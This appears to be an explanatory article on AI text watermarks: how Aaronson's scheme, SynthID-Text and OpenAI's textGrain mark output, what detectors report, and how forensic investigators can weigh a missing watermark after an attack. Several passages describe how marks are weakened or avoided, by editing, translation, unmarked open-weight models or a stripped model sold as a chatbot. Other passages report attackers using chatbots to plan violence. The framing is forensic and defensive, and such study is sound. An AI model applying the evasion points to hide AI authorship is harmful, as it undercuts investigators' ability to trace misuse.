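# What a missing AI watermark shows about the text found after an attack

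## How a text watermark works and what a test for it reports

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in an AI model's word choices, invisible to readers but detectable with a secret key. Some AI providers add one to the text their models write, and a program called a detector can test a document for it. Suppose investigators recover a written protocol after a biological or chemical attack and run one provider's detector on it. The detector finds no watermark, and someone on the team concludes that nobody used AI to write the protocol. The same question of whether someone used AI can arise for any of the attack materials, meaning the notes, plans, protocols, messages and files that the investigation recovers.

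How strongly the result supports the conclusion depends on how the watermark gets into a text and what the detector measures.

### Replacing chance with a key

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 200 tokens are about 150 English words. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers.

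Many of these draws make no difference to the reader. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The model is very unlikely to continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. Suppose each has a probability of one half. Ordinarily, a random number decides which one appears.

A watermark changes where that number comes from. The software runs a secret key and the few tokens just before the gap through a hash function, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. It uses the output to give each candidate a number between 0 and 1, say 0.83 for "overcast" and 0.41 for "grey", and in the simplest scheme it picks the word with the higher number. Different preceding words would produce different numbers, and across many contexts "grey" would be picked as often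 as "overcast", so a reader doesn't notice a preference for either word.

Anyone who holds the key can later recalculate the number behind each word from the text, without the model or the original question. These numbers average about 0.5 if the writer did not know the key, and about 0.67 if software took the higher of two numbers at every step. A gap of that size could easily be luck in one sentence, but not over several pages.

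A watermark needs the model to have some freedom in choosing the next token. This freedom is called entropy, and real text does not offer an even choice at every step. In another of Anthropic's examples, only "Mathematica" is right after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the software will write it whatever number the key produces. Such words carry no trace of the key and pull the average back toward 0.5. A protocol full of fixed names and quantities probably contains many of these words.

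### From Aaronson's proposal to SynthID-Text

The idea goes back to Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist on leave at OpenAI. In November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he described a tool for proving later that a text came from GPT, OpenAI's language model. The software would choose each token with a pseudorandom function whose key only OpenAI knew. A detector would then add up a score over every short run of consecutive tokens and check whether the total was abnormally large. Where several tokens were equally probable, as with "overcast" and "grey" above, the software would choose the one with the highest score.

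When tokens have unequal probabilities, the software takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a keyed number that follows a fixed bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), and picks the token with the largest total. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is still picked exactly as often as the model's probabilities specify. Aaronson later called this the Gumbel Softmax Scheme in *Theory and AI Alignment*. The OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a working prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. OpenAI did not release a text watermark at the time.

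In May 2024, Google DeepMind announced in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* that the Gemini app and website would watermark their text. Dathathri, See and colleagues described the full method, SynthID-Text, that October in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature*. Anthropic's watermark for Claude is a version of the same method.

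SynthID-Text begins, like the simple scheme, with the key and the preceding tokens, four of them in the published experiments. A hash of these gives a seed, and the seed feeds several scoring functions, each of which assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The next token then has to win a knockout tournament. With three scoring functions it runs as follows:

1. The software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities. A likely token can appear among them several times.
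2. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the one with the higher score under the first function goes through, and chance decides ties.
3. The four winners meet in new pairs under the second function, and the last two under the third. The final winner becomes the next token in the text.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 tournament rounds. Actually running that many would require more than a billion candidates, so they also provide a version that does the equivalent calculation on the whole list of probabilities at once. The extra work slowed text generation by about half a percent on one Google model with 7 billion parameters.

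When two words, such as "overcast" and "grey", are equally likely, one round of the tournament changes nothing half the time, because the key gives both words the same score. When the scores differ, the word with the 1 wins unless both candidates drawn are the other word, so it wins three times in four. On average the chosen word then scores 0.625, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. Later rounds add less because each one uses up some of the available entropy. Where the model has only one acceptable token, every candidate is that token and the average stays at 0.5.

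If each match is between exactly two candidates, each token keeps the probability the model gave it, averaged over the seeds. Larger matches leave a stronger mark but distort these probabilities and somewhat reduce the text's quality. Google chose matches of two for Gemini.

To check whether users would notice the watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, and compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The marked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

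Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that Google ran the Gemini comparison itself, published only totals, and tested a configuration in which equal quality follows from the design. Their own experiment is smaller but a better check. Using two open-weight models and 500 prompts, they generated one marked answer and two unmarked answers to each prompt, with a different random seed for each unmarked answer. The marked answers differed from the unmarked ones no more than the two unmarked answers differed from each other. On programming problems, marked code from one model passed its tests 60.7% of the time and unmarked code 63.8%, while the other model showed no loss.

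All of this evidence concerns the quality of the text. For an investigator, it shows only that nobody can confirm or correct a detector's result by reading the document closely. A trial of 20 million responses in which users noticed nothing does not show how often the detector succeeds.

### What the detector computes

The basic SynthID-Text detector recomputes every token's scores, each of which is 0 or 1, and takes their mean. A text of T tokens scored over m rounds has m × T scores. The mean should be near 0.5 for unmarked text and somewhat higher for marked text. The refined versions weight the rounds differently or learn from examples, but they start from the same scores.

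Scores for unmarked text vary around 0.5, so the operator has to choose a threshold above which the detector reports a watermark. The operator usually runs the detector on a large collection of unmarked texts and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, often 1%, score above it. That share is the false-positive rate. The share of marked texts that score above the same threshold is the detection rate.

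As a rough example, a passage of 200 tokens with 30 rounds yields 6,000 zeros and ones. If they behave like independent coin tosses, a threshold of about 0.515 on their average will wrongly flag only 1% of unmarked passages. A passage of 50 tokens yields 1,500 values, so its average varies more by chance, and the threshold must rise to about 0.530 to keep the same error rate. If a marked passage of 200 tokens averages only 0.51 because the model had little choice of tokens, the detector reports no watermark, even though the mark is present and has shifted the score.

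The operator sets the false-positive rate in advance, but the detection rate depends on the text's length, its entropy and how people changed it afterwards. A stricter threshold flags fewer unmarked texts but misses more marked ones. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports a detection rate of about 80% for OpenAI's watermark in 200-token passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, about one in five marked passages tests negative.

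False-positive rates are comparatively easy to verify because unmarked text is plentiful. For a newer watermark, *TextSeal* (2026) tested the detector on 1 million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each and found that a version weighted by entropy kept to its nominal rate. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* that with the right combination of words, a text as short as a tweet could have a false-positive chance of one in 10,000. These rates matter a great deal when a detector reports a watermark, but they don't help interpret a negative result, because a detector that never reported a watermark would have a false-positive rate of zero.

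According to Google's *SynthID* documentation for developers, the detector in Google's open-source code can return "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", with two adjustable thresholds separating the three. Someone who reads only "no watermark found" in a laboratory report cannot tell whether the detector returned "not watermarked" or "uncertain".

### Why each key finds only one provider's mark

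Suppose investigators run Google's detector on a text that a watermarked Claude model wrote. The detector computes its zeros and ones with Google's key, but Claude's tokens followed a different key. The zeros and ones are therefore effectively random, and their average is near 0.5. Text by a person or an unmarked model gives the same result. Anthropic says its own key can help estimate whether Claude wrote part of a text but cannot detect another company's AI or confirm that a human was the writer.

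Providers also differ in method. OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, sorts the vocabulary into blocks and uses a secret key to favor some blocks over others, with a limit on how much of the model's randomness the key may replace. Some chance therefore remains in the choice of the next token, whereas in Aaronson's scheme the key fully determines it. To test for textGrain, the detector must first rebuild the blocks and their scores from the key. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that when editing has left only a small fraction of the marked tokens in place, under some conditions Aaronson's watermark could still be detected in a long enough text but no test could detect textGrain's. Their result concerns limits in very long texts and does not translate directly into a detection rate for a two-page note.

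Google's documentation explains that two models can share a watermark if they divide text into the same tokens and their operators use the same keys and settings. But Nemecek and colleagues found that competing providers each use their own scheme and keys, and that no shared detector exists. Providers have good reason to keep their keys private, since anyone who obtained one could put that provider's watermark on other text. A laboratory reporting a negative result should therefore always name the provider whose key it used, rather than report "no AI watermark", because no single detector can test for every provider's watermark.

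### Metadata, logs and style detectors

People easily confuse a watermark test with other ways of checking for AI involvement, but a negative result on one applies only partly, if at all, to the others.

File metadata is information stored alongside a document's contents. When Claude produces an image or another supported file, Anthropic attaches a signed note, under the C2PA industry standard, recording that Claude made or processed the file. A text watermark is in the words themselves, so a printed page can still carry one even though it has no metadata to examine.

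Provider logs are AI companies' records of what their models wrote. Aaronson considered storing every output in a database and searching it on request, and thought that high-stakes cases involving law enforcement might require this. One objection was privacy, since an answer about one text could reveal how other people use the model. Another was that some text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers, is hard to attribute because many sources would produce it identically. A log search does not depend on entropy or a statistical threshold, and it can in principle find output that never had a watermark.

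Style detectors such as Pangram and Turnitin use a model trained on human and AI writing to classify which of the two a new passage resembles, so they need no key. Anthropic gives unusually frequent use of the word "quietly" as an example of a habit that can reveal AI text. Style detectors can flag text from a model that adds no watermark, which a watermark detector cannot do, but their accuracy depends on how much AI prose differs from human prose. OpenAI withdrew its style detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. Dathathri and colleagues add that such tools do poorly on kinds of text that were not in their training data, and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. A protocol recovered after an attack could well be both an unusual kind of text and written by a non-native speaker.

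Watermarks, signed file notes and logs all depend on the company that runs the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Self-hosting means running a model on one's own or rented hardware, outside its developer's service. The user's software then draws each token, and the user decides whether it uses a watermark key to do so.

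## How to weigh a missing watermark

Someone who asks whether AI was involved in an attack may be asking whether an AI wrote the recovered text, whether an AI helped with the attack, or whether the attack would have failed without AI. These questions are easy to confuse, and a watermark test provides direct evidence only about the first.

### Authorship, help and dependence

An attacker can get a great deal of help from AI and leave no AI-written document behind. In the hours before the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the student who now faces murder charges asked ChatGPT about firearms, earlier mass shootings and the busiest time at the student union, according to chat logs described in Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Suppose someone in that position writes the useful parts of the answers in a notebook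 in their own words. No provider's detector will find a watermark in the notebook, and that result will be correct because a person wrote the text.

Text can also carry a watermark when an AI supplied only the wording. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could add a watermark to a human draft by having Claude clean it up, translate it or format it. Likewise, an attacker who worked out every step alone and then had a chatbot translate the protocol could leave a watermarked text.

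Whether an attack depended on AI turns on what would have happened without it. Police in Las Vegas said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel there on New Year's Day 2025 had researched explosives with ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped plan Tesla cybertruck attack, police say* reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT had given him only information that was already public. Both can be right, because ChatGPT may have helped him even if the attack didn't depend on it.

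A car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people, raises the same problem. The plotters' engineer had used both ChatGPT and YouTube, according to a report by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism covered in The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). To decide whether the plot depended on ChatGPT, an investigator would need to know what the engineer could have learned from YouTube alone, which a watermark test can't show whether its result is positive or negative.

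### The chance of a negative result

Forensic scientists often weigh a finding with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Here the finding is a negative watermark test, and the hypotheses are that an AI wrote the text and that a person did. Multiplying the odds of AI authorship before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more the result counts against AI authorship.

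If a person wrote the text, a negative result is almost certain, so the bottom of the fraction is 1, apart from rare false positives. The top takes more work. For each source from which the text could have come, such as one provider's chatbot or a self-hosted model, the investigator needs four probabilities:

- u, that this source produced the text, if an AI did
- m, that the source marked the text when writing it
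- r, that the laboratory ran the detector for this source's watermark
- d, that the detector would find the mark in the version that investigators recovered

Each of these assumes that the ones before it hold, so d is the detection rate for marked text of this length and kind, not for text in general. Multiplying the four gives the chance that the AI text came from this source and tested positive. If only one source wrote the text, the products for different sources do not overlap, and adding them up gives the total chance of a positive result, s:

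s = u₁m₁r₁d₁ + u₂m₂r₂d₂ + …

The chance of a negative result if an AI wrote the text is then 1 − s. The likelihood ratio for AI authorship is also 1 − s, because the chance of a negative result if a human wrote the text is 1.

In an invented example, investigators think that if an AI wrote the protocol, there is a 50% chance it was provider A's model, a 30% chance it was provider B's and a 20% chance it was a self-hosted model with no watermark. Both providers mark 80% of such text, each detector would find the mark 75% of the time, and the laboratory has run only A's. Provider A contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.3 to s. Provider B contributes nothing because r is 0, nor does the self-hosted model, because m is 0. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.7, and a 50% probability of AI authorship falls to 41%. If the laboratory also ran B's detector and found nothing, s would be 0.48 and the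 probability would fall to 34%. Allowing for a 1% false-positive rate on A's detector changes the ratio only from 0.7 to 0.701.

In practice, r is rarely a matter of chance, because the laboratory knows which detectors it ran. The value of m depends on the date, the place and the product. OpenAI announced only in October 2026, in an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), that it was extending its marking to text in the EU. Anthropic warns that several older Claude models may not reliably mark their text when the user changes certain sampling settings.

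OpenAI lists reasons why its checking tool may find no signal in an image or audio file that its own products made, and most of them fit the formula. The file may be older than the signals or come from a product that doesn't add them, which lowers m. Edits may have degraded the watermark, or an audio clip may be too short, which lowers d.

A closely related formula also appears in DNA work. *More on the question ‘When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?’* (Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) considers a man accused of attacking a woman who spat several times on his face and T-shirt. Police arrest him 20 minutes later in the same shirt, and the laboratory finds only his own DNA on it. If he is guilty, either her DNA never reached the shirt or the laboratory failed to recover it, and the shirt also carried no stranger's DNA. If he is innocent, the shirt only had to carry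 no stranger's DNA. The absence of a stranger's DNA is equally probable either way and cancels out, so the likelihood ratio is the probability of finding none of her DNA if he is guilty. For a watermark, the corresponding probability is 1 − s.

In a variation by Taroni and colleagues, everyone agrees that the attacker spat on the victim, but not on whether the attacker was the suspect or another man. If both men would have left traces equally easily, finding no foreign DNA on her shirt is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Likewise, a missing watermark doesn't help decide which of two people had the same chatbot write a protocol.

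### What different values of s do to a prior

The effect of a negative result depends on s and on how probable AI authorship seemed before the test.

| s | Likelihood ratio (1 − s) | Probability of AI authorship after a negative result, if it was 50% before | If it was 90% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 44% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 5% | 31% |

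To conclude from one negative test that nobody used AI to write the protocol, the team member needs something like the bottom row and a prior that wasn't high. That row is hard to reach. Suppose there is only one possible marked source, the laboratory has run its detector, and u, m and d are each 0.9. Then s is only 0.73, and a 50% prior falls to 21%. For s to reach 0.95, u, m and d would each have to be about 0.98.

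Coverage limits how far better detectors can lower the likelihood ratio. It is the sum of u × m over all sources, which is the share of the AI text available to a suspect that would have been marked when written. In the invented example coverage is 0.64, so the likelihood ratio could not fall below 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, even if the laboratory ran both providers' detectors and neither ever missed a mark.

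A negative result also moves suspicion from one AI source to another. In the same example, when only A's detector is run, provider A's share of the AI hypothesis falls from 50% to 29%, while provider B's rises from 30% to 43% and the self-hosted model's from 20% to 29%. An investigator who still has other reasons to suspect AI should therefore look more closely at the sources the test didn't cover.

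A missing watermark is weaker evidence against the claim that AI helped with the attack than against the claim that AI wrote the document. Suppose that if AI helped, there is a one-in-three chance that it wrote this document, and that if it did not help, a person wrote it. With s at 0.3, the likelihood ratio for AI help is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9, so a 50% probability that AI helped falls only to 47%.

### Whether absence of evidence counts at all

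Thompson and Scurich (2018), in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, define negative forensic evidence as the failure to find a trace after looking for it. They warn that dismissing such evidence with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can mislead. Some people would use the same slogan to give a missing watermark no weight. Forensic scientists use it, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, used it in 2002 about the failure of UN inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq (Stephens, 2011, *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*).

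Whether an AI or a person wrote the text, the probabilities of a positive and a negative watermark test result add up to 1. So if a positive result is more likely when an AI wrote the text, a negative result must be more likely when a person did, and it therefore counts at least a little against AI authorship.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality quoted by Econlib, makes the same point by saying that the probability before a test is a weighted average of the probabilities that the possible results would lead to. In the invented example, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the investigators had a 16% chance of a positive result, which would have raised the probability of AI authorship from 50% to 97%. They had an 84% chance of a negative result, which lowers it to 41%. The fall is small because the large rise was improbable, and it would be larger if a positive result had been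 more likely.

The philosopher Elliott Sober accepted this argument in a 2009 paper and read the slogan charitably, as saying that absence of evidence is usually only very weak evidence of absence. In his main example, finding a fossil intermediate between two species supports the view that they share an ancestor, but failing to find one hardly counts against it, because a search could easily miss such a fossil even if the animal existed. For watermarks, Sober's reading means that s is often small. Whether it is small depends on the case, and it might not be where coverage is high and the text is long.

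Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, thinks this reading makes people who repeat the slogan mean something quite different from what they say. He takes it to mean that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. To judge how strongly a missing fossil counts, a scientist must estimate how the animal lived, how likely a specimen was to fossilize, and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists disagree about these estimates, so they can agree that the missing fossil counts against the animal's existence without agreeing on how much. Strevens argues that agreement on the direction of the evidence is worthless without some agreement on its strength.

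The estimate of s has the same weakness. If one expert puts s at 0.2 and another at 0.7, a negative result lowers the first expert's probability from 50% to 44% and the second's to 23%. A positive result would leave them closer together, since with a false-positive rate of 1% both would end up above 95%.

Strevens's objection applies most strongly to u, which is a judgment about what an unknown person would have used. The other three factors are less open to dispute. The laboratory's records establish r, the providers' documentation narrows m, and anyone with access to a detector can estimate d by running it on marked texts of the same length and kind. Strevens also concedes that the strict view may go too far, since it would mean that a failed search never counts as scientific evidence unless it covers every possible place. When people disagree about u, it is better to give a range for s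 and state the value of u assumed at each end.

Another critic, Nunley, says in *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober’s Defense of Common Ancestry* that Sober's general account of how to compare the strength of evidence from finding something and from not finding it is flawed and seems inconsistent. Even if Nunley is right, the direction of the effect does not depend on that account, because it follows from arithmetic.

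The slogan does hold when nobody has looked. Lawyers and forensic scientists call this missing evidence, and Taroni and colleagues illustrate it with a lawsuit over a car collision. The defendant's car is red, and the plaintiff has produced no evidence of paint, red or otherwise, on his own car. A case file that doesn't mention a watermark leaves a similar gap. The laboratory may have found none, or it may never have run a detector, so a reader can't assume that a test came back negative.

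A missing trace is also no evidence when background knowledge makes the trace equally unlikely whether or not the hypothesis is true. Stephens imagines looking for bear tracks around a cabin while staying with a friend who always covers them up. Clean snow is then no evidence about whether bears have been there. Taroni and colleagues make the same point about a suspect who changed his T-shirt right after the alleged attack. The same applies to a watermark when there is solid evidence that the suspect had access only to unmarked models, which makes s 0 however good the detector is.

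Lay people seem able to follow this reasoning if they know the detection probability. In a mock-jury experiment that Temple Law School summarizes, participants rated the case as weaker and voted to convict less often after a negative forensic test when the probability of detection was 100% than when it was 0%. A report that gives only the result "no watermark found" omits the detection probability that readers need to weigh it.

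### People who choose unmarked tools

Market share is probably too high an estimate of u. It would give a provider with half of all chatbot use a u of 0.5, but people who plan attacks are not a random sample of chatbot users, and some of them want to hide what they use. The programmer Simon Willison argued that someone determined to cheat can choose among several capable models that add no watermark (Willison, 2024). A marked provider's share is therefore probably lower among people trying to hide AI use than in the general market, in which case calculating s from market share overstates it.

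This selection effect depends on how many attackers take such care. If half of the attackers who use AI avoid marked services and the rest choose services in proportion to market share, s in the invented example halves from 0.3 to 0.15. A negative result then lowers a 50% prior to 46% instead of 41%.

Refusals have a similar effect, even on people who have never heard of watermarks. Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models almost 2,400 prompts based on real terrorism cases. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* reports that Claude refused 89% of them outright, while an open-weight model without its safeguards answered every one. The researchers tested a more advanced, paid version of Claude, so its higher refusal rate is not directly comparable with other chatbots' rates. A person who asks Claude for a weapons protocol and is refused may well turn to a more compliant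 model, which may not add a watermark. The effect should be much weaker for a polite email to a landlord, which any chatbot would write. So u can differ between two documents from the same suspect's laptop.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told LBC that open-weight models are not household names, "but obviously with terrorists they are". Extremists can get text from one without the technical skill to run it themselves. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the organization's second round of tests found an open-weight model that a self-described National Socialist had stripped of its safeguards and was selling as a chatbot for $14.88.

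Many offenders, however, seem to take no care at all. The accused in the Florida case exchanged more than 6,600 messages with ChatGPT in a year, and according to Mother Jones he sent the last about three minutes before the attack began. Supporters of Islamic State have shared links to their chatbot conversations on Telegram, according to El Mostrador's *¿Y si Al Qaeda usa la IA para organizar ataques terroristas?* (2026), and members of Boko Haram told Cambridge University researchers that the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks and design bombs. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, who works on strategic risks at OpenAI, told the public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that the many cases involving ChatGPT were no surprise, because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. If he is right, offenders' choice of chatbot does partly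 reflect its popularity.

These cases are good evidence against setting u near zero for the big providers, but poor evidence of how common carelessness is. Most lists of AI-assisted attacks consist of cases where somebody discovered the AI use, usually because the attacker left an account or a chat history. An attacker who ran a private model and wiped the computer would be missing from them. The Boko Haram interviews are less affected by this problem because members described their own use. The known cases also mostly involve guns, knives and explosives, and a group that spends months on a biological or chemical weapon might be more careful than a lone gunman.

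Other evidence in the investigation can change how likely it is that an AI user was careless. Suppose again that half of the attackers who use AI are careless, and that a search of phones, computers and online accounts would expose nine in ten of the careless ones but none of the careful ones. If the search finds nothing, only about 9% of the remaining AI scenarios involve a careless user, and s drops from 0.15 to about 0.03. The failed search is also evidence against AI authorship, and it is stronger than the watermark test. But treating the two negative findings as independent would count most of the careless users twice.

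## Which providers mark their text, since when and where

By early December 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had said that they watermark text from at least some of their products. There is no public evidence of a text watermark from ten other large providers. Google has marked text in its Gemini app since May 2024. Anthropic began in August 2026 and marks Claude's text worldwide. OpenAI began in October 2026 and marks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU. An investigator therefore needs to know which product the suspect might have used, where and when, to estimate m, the probability that a source marked the text when writing it.

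### The European rule behind the watermarks

Anthropic and OpenAI started marking text largely because of Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Hamit (2026) reported in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that the rules also bind companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it.

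Providers had to comply with the marking duty at once for systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave them until 2 December 2026 for older systems, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Providers don't have to label anything their systems produced before 2 August.

Article 50(2) does not specify a marking technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives the practical detail. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. For most content, it asks for at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), free-form text needs only one layer because it cannot carry metadata. That layer is a watermark, required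 only for text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

A provider can therefore follow the Code and still leave a short message unmarked. The limit would exempt many messages between plotters, but not a protocol of several pages. Some providers mark more than the Code requires. Anthropic says in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that its watermark applies to all text from a supported model. A short passage from Claude should then carry a mark, although the detector may well miss it.

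Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* explains that the duty also applies to firms that build a service on another company's model. Many of these firms would rather rely on the model developer's watermark than add their own, and the Commission's guidelines allow this if both the marking and a means of detection are available. Text from an unfamiliar chatbot may well carry Google's or Anthropic's watermark, so the laboratory can't choose a detector until it knows which model the service used.

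### Google

Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024) reported that Google's May 2024 announcement covered the Gemini app and website, where text is marked automatically. The announcement did not mention text that developers get through Google's API, which lets their own software send requests to a model.

This gap lasted until August 2026, when a developer with a small EU-based game asked about it on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*. Someone answering for Google first said that API text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. On 19 August, after checking with the team, that person posted a correction saying that the SynthID watermark is in text from the API, from AI Studio, Google's web tool for trying its models, and from Antigravity, its programming environment.

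Other developers then asked when this had started. Google replied that it does not publish start dates for individual models, and that answers on the forum are for information and not legal advice. It did not specifically answer questions about Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, or structured output such as JSON, a format programs use to exchange data.

The correction is probably right, since its writer had gone back to check. But one forum post is weak evidence for a statement in a case file, especially when it reverses an earlier post by the same person. Google's announcement, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), does not settle the matter either, because it discusses SynthID only in general terms. For text from the Gemini API before 19 August 2026, m could be anything from 0 to 1, and an investigator would have to ask Google about the particular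 model and date. This is much less of a problem for text from the Gemini app.

The model named in a developer's records may also not be the one that produced the text. Google said that from 1 December 2026 it would redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A program whose code still names the old model could therefore have received its text from the new one.

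### Anthropic

Anthropic committed to marking text from every Claude model launched on or after 2 August 2026. At first it left out older models, as the United Nations University noted that month. By early December it had added many of them, and its list of supported models had 19 entries.

- Thirteen models have no stated exception: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; and Haiku 5.5.
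- Six older models may not reliably mark their text at non-default sampling settings: Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6; and Haiku 4.5.

The settings are temperature, top_p and top_k. Temperature controls how often the software picks the most likely tokens, and the other two exclude unlikely tokens. Developers usually change these settings through the API, so the exception should matter little for someone who typed questions into the Claude app. If a suspect wrote a program that called one of the six models, the code may show which settings it used.

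Otherwise the coverage is broad, including the Claude apps, the API, the programming tool Claude Code and two workplace products, Claude Cowork and Claude Tag. Supported models also mark their text when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service, apparently except for Opus 3. Anthropic applies the watermark wherever it offers Claude, so m does not depend on whether the suspect was in Paris or Delhi.

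Anthropic's list doesn't include the dates when older models gained their watermarks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared providers in late 2025 and found no text watermark at Anthropic, where it looked at Claude Sonnet 4.5. A year later, that model was on Anthropic's list of supported models. Text that Sonnet 4.5 wrote in November 2025 therefore almost certainly has no watermark, while text it wrote in December 2026 at default settings should have one. It is unclear from the public record whether text it wrote in September 2026 has one.

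### OpenAI

OpenAI had a text watermark years before it released one. An August 2024 update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) explains the delay. The method was highly accurate and could survive paraphrasing, but it was weaker against changes to the whole text, such as machine translation, and OpenAI thought bad actors could trivially get around it. The company also worried that a watermark would stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. It added that even a low false-positive rate would produce many false alarms across a very large volume of text. It put images, audio and video first because they were widely considered riskier.

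ChatGPT had no released text watermark for almost four years, from its launch in November 2022 until October 2026. A negative result from OpenAI's detector therefore cannot be used to tell whether ChatGPT wrote a text in that period.

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presented its watermark, textGrain, as a response to the AI Act. Rijo describes different terms for different products:

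- In ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex, OpenAI would mark eligible text by default for users in the EU, on free and paid plans alike, with the rollout spread over the following weeks.
- In the API, customers in any country could turn the watermark on for certain models from the day of the announcement. It stays off unless they do.
- For OpenAI models that customers reach through other companies' cloud services, OpenAI was still working on marking with those companies.

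OpenAI did not name the API models or the criteria that make ChatGPT or Codex text eligible. It also gave no end date for the rollout. On 6 November, the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) still described the ChatGPT watermark as rolling out. For a ChatGPT text from an EU user in October or November 2026, m is therefore between 0 and 1, and it probably rises over those weeks.

The default has not changed outside the EU, so a British or American user who opened ChatGPT in December 2026 would ordinarily still get unmarked text. An app that runs on OpenAI's API would also ordinarily produce unmarked text, in any country, unless its developer had turned the watermark on. An investigator who learns that a suspect used such an app can ask its developer about the setting, since OpenAI's general announcement doesn't include the settings of individual apps.

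### Signatures without watermarks

A provider's signature on the Code does not prove that the provider marks its text. The European Commission's list, updated on 18 November 2026, has 103 signatories for the section on marking and detection. They include Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Cohere. Amazon, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list.

A company that signs the Code is saying that it intends to follow it. Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council have signed the same section, but that doesn't imply that either has a language model with its own watermark. Even OpenAI was still "working to expand provenance measures" to text when it declared its support for the Code in a statement about its work in Europe.

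According to its public documentation, Microsoft offers users of Microsoft 365, its office software, a watermark for AI-generated images, video and audio, but it does not mention text there. Meta attaches signed metadata to synthetic media, according to InfoQ (2026). The Future of Life Institute found visible labels and invisible watermarks on Meta's images but no watermark in its text. The signature is the only relevant public fact about Mistral and Cohere.

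Reports that Meta refused to sign the EU's code usually concern a different document, the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which deals with matters such as safety and copyright. Generative AI Safeguards, a website about compliance, lists Meta and all the Chinese providers as having refused the 2025 code, and xAI as having accepted part of it. Meta's refusal has no bearing on whether it marks text today.

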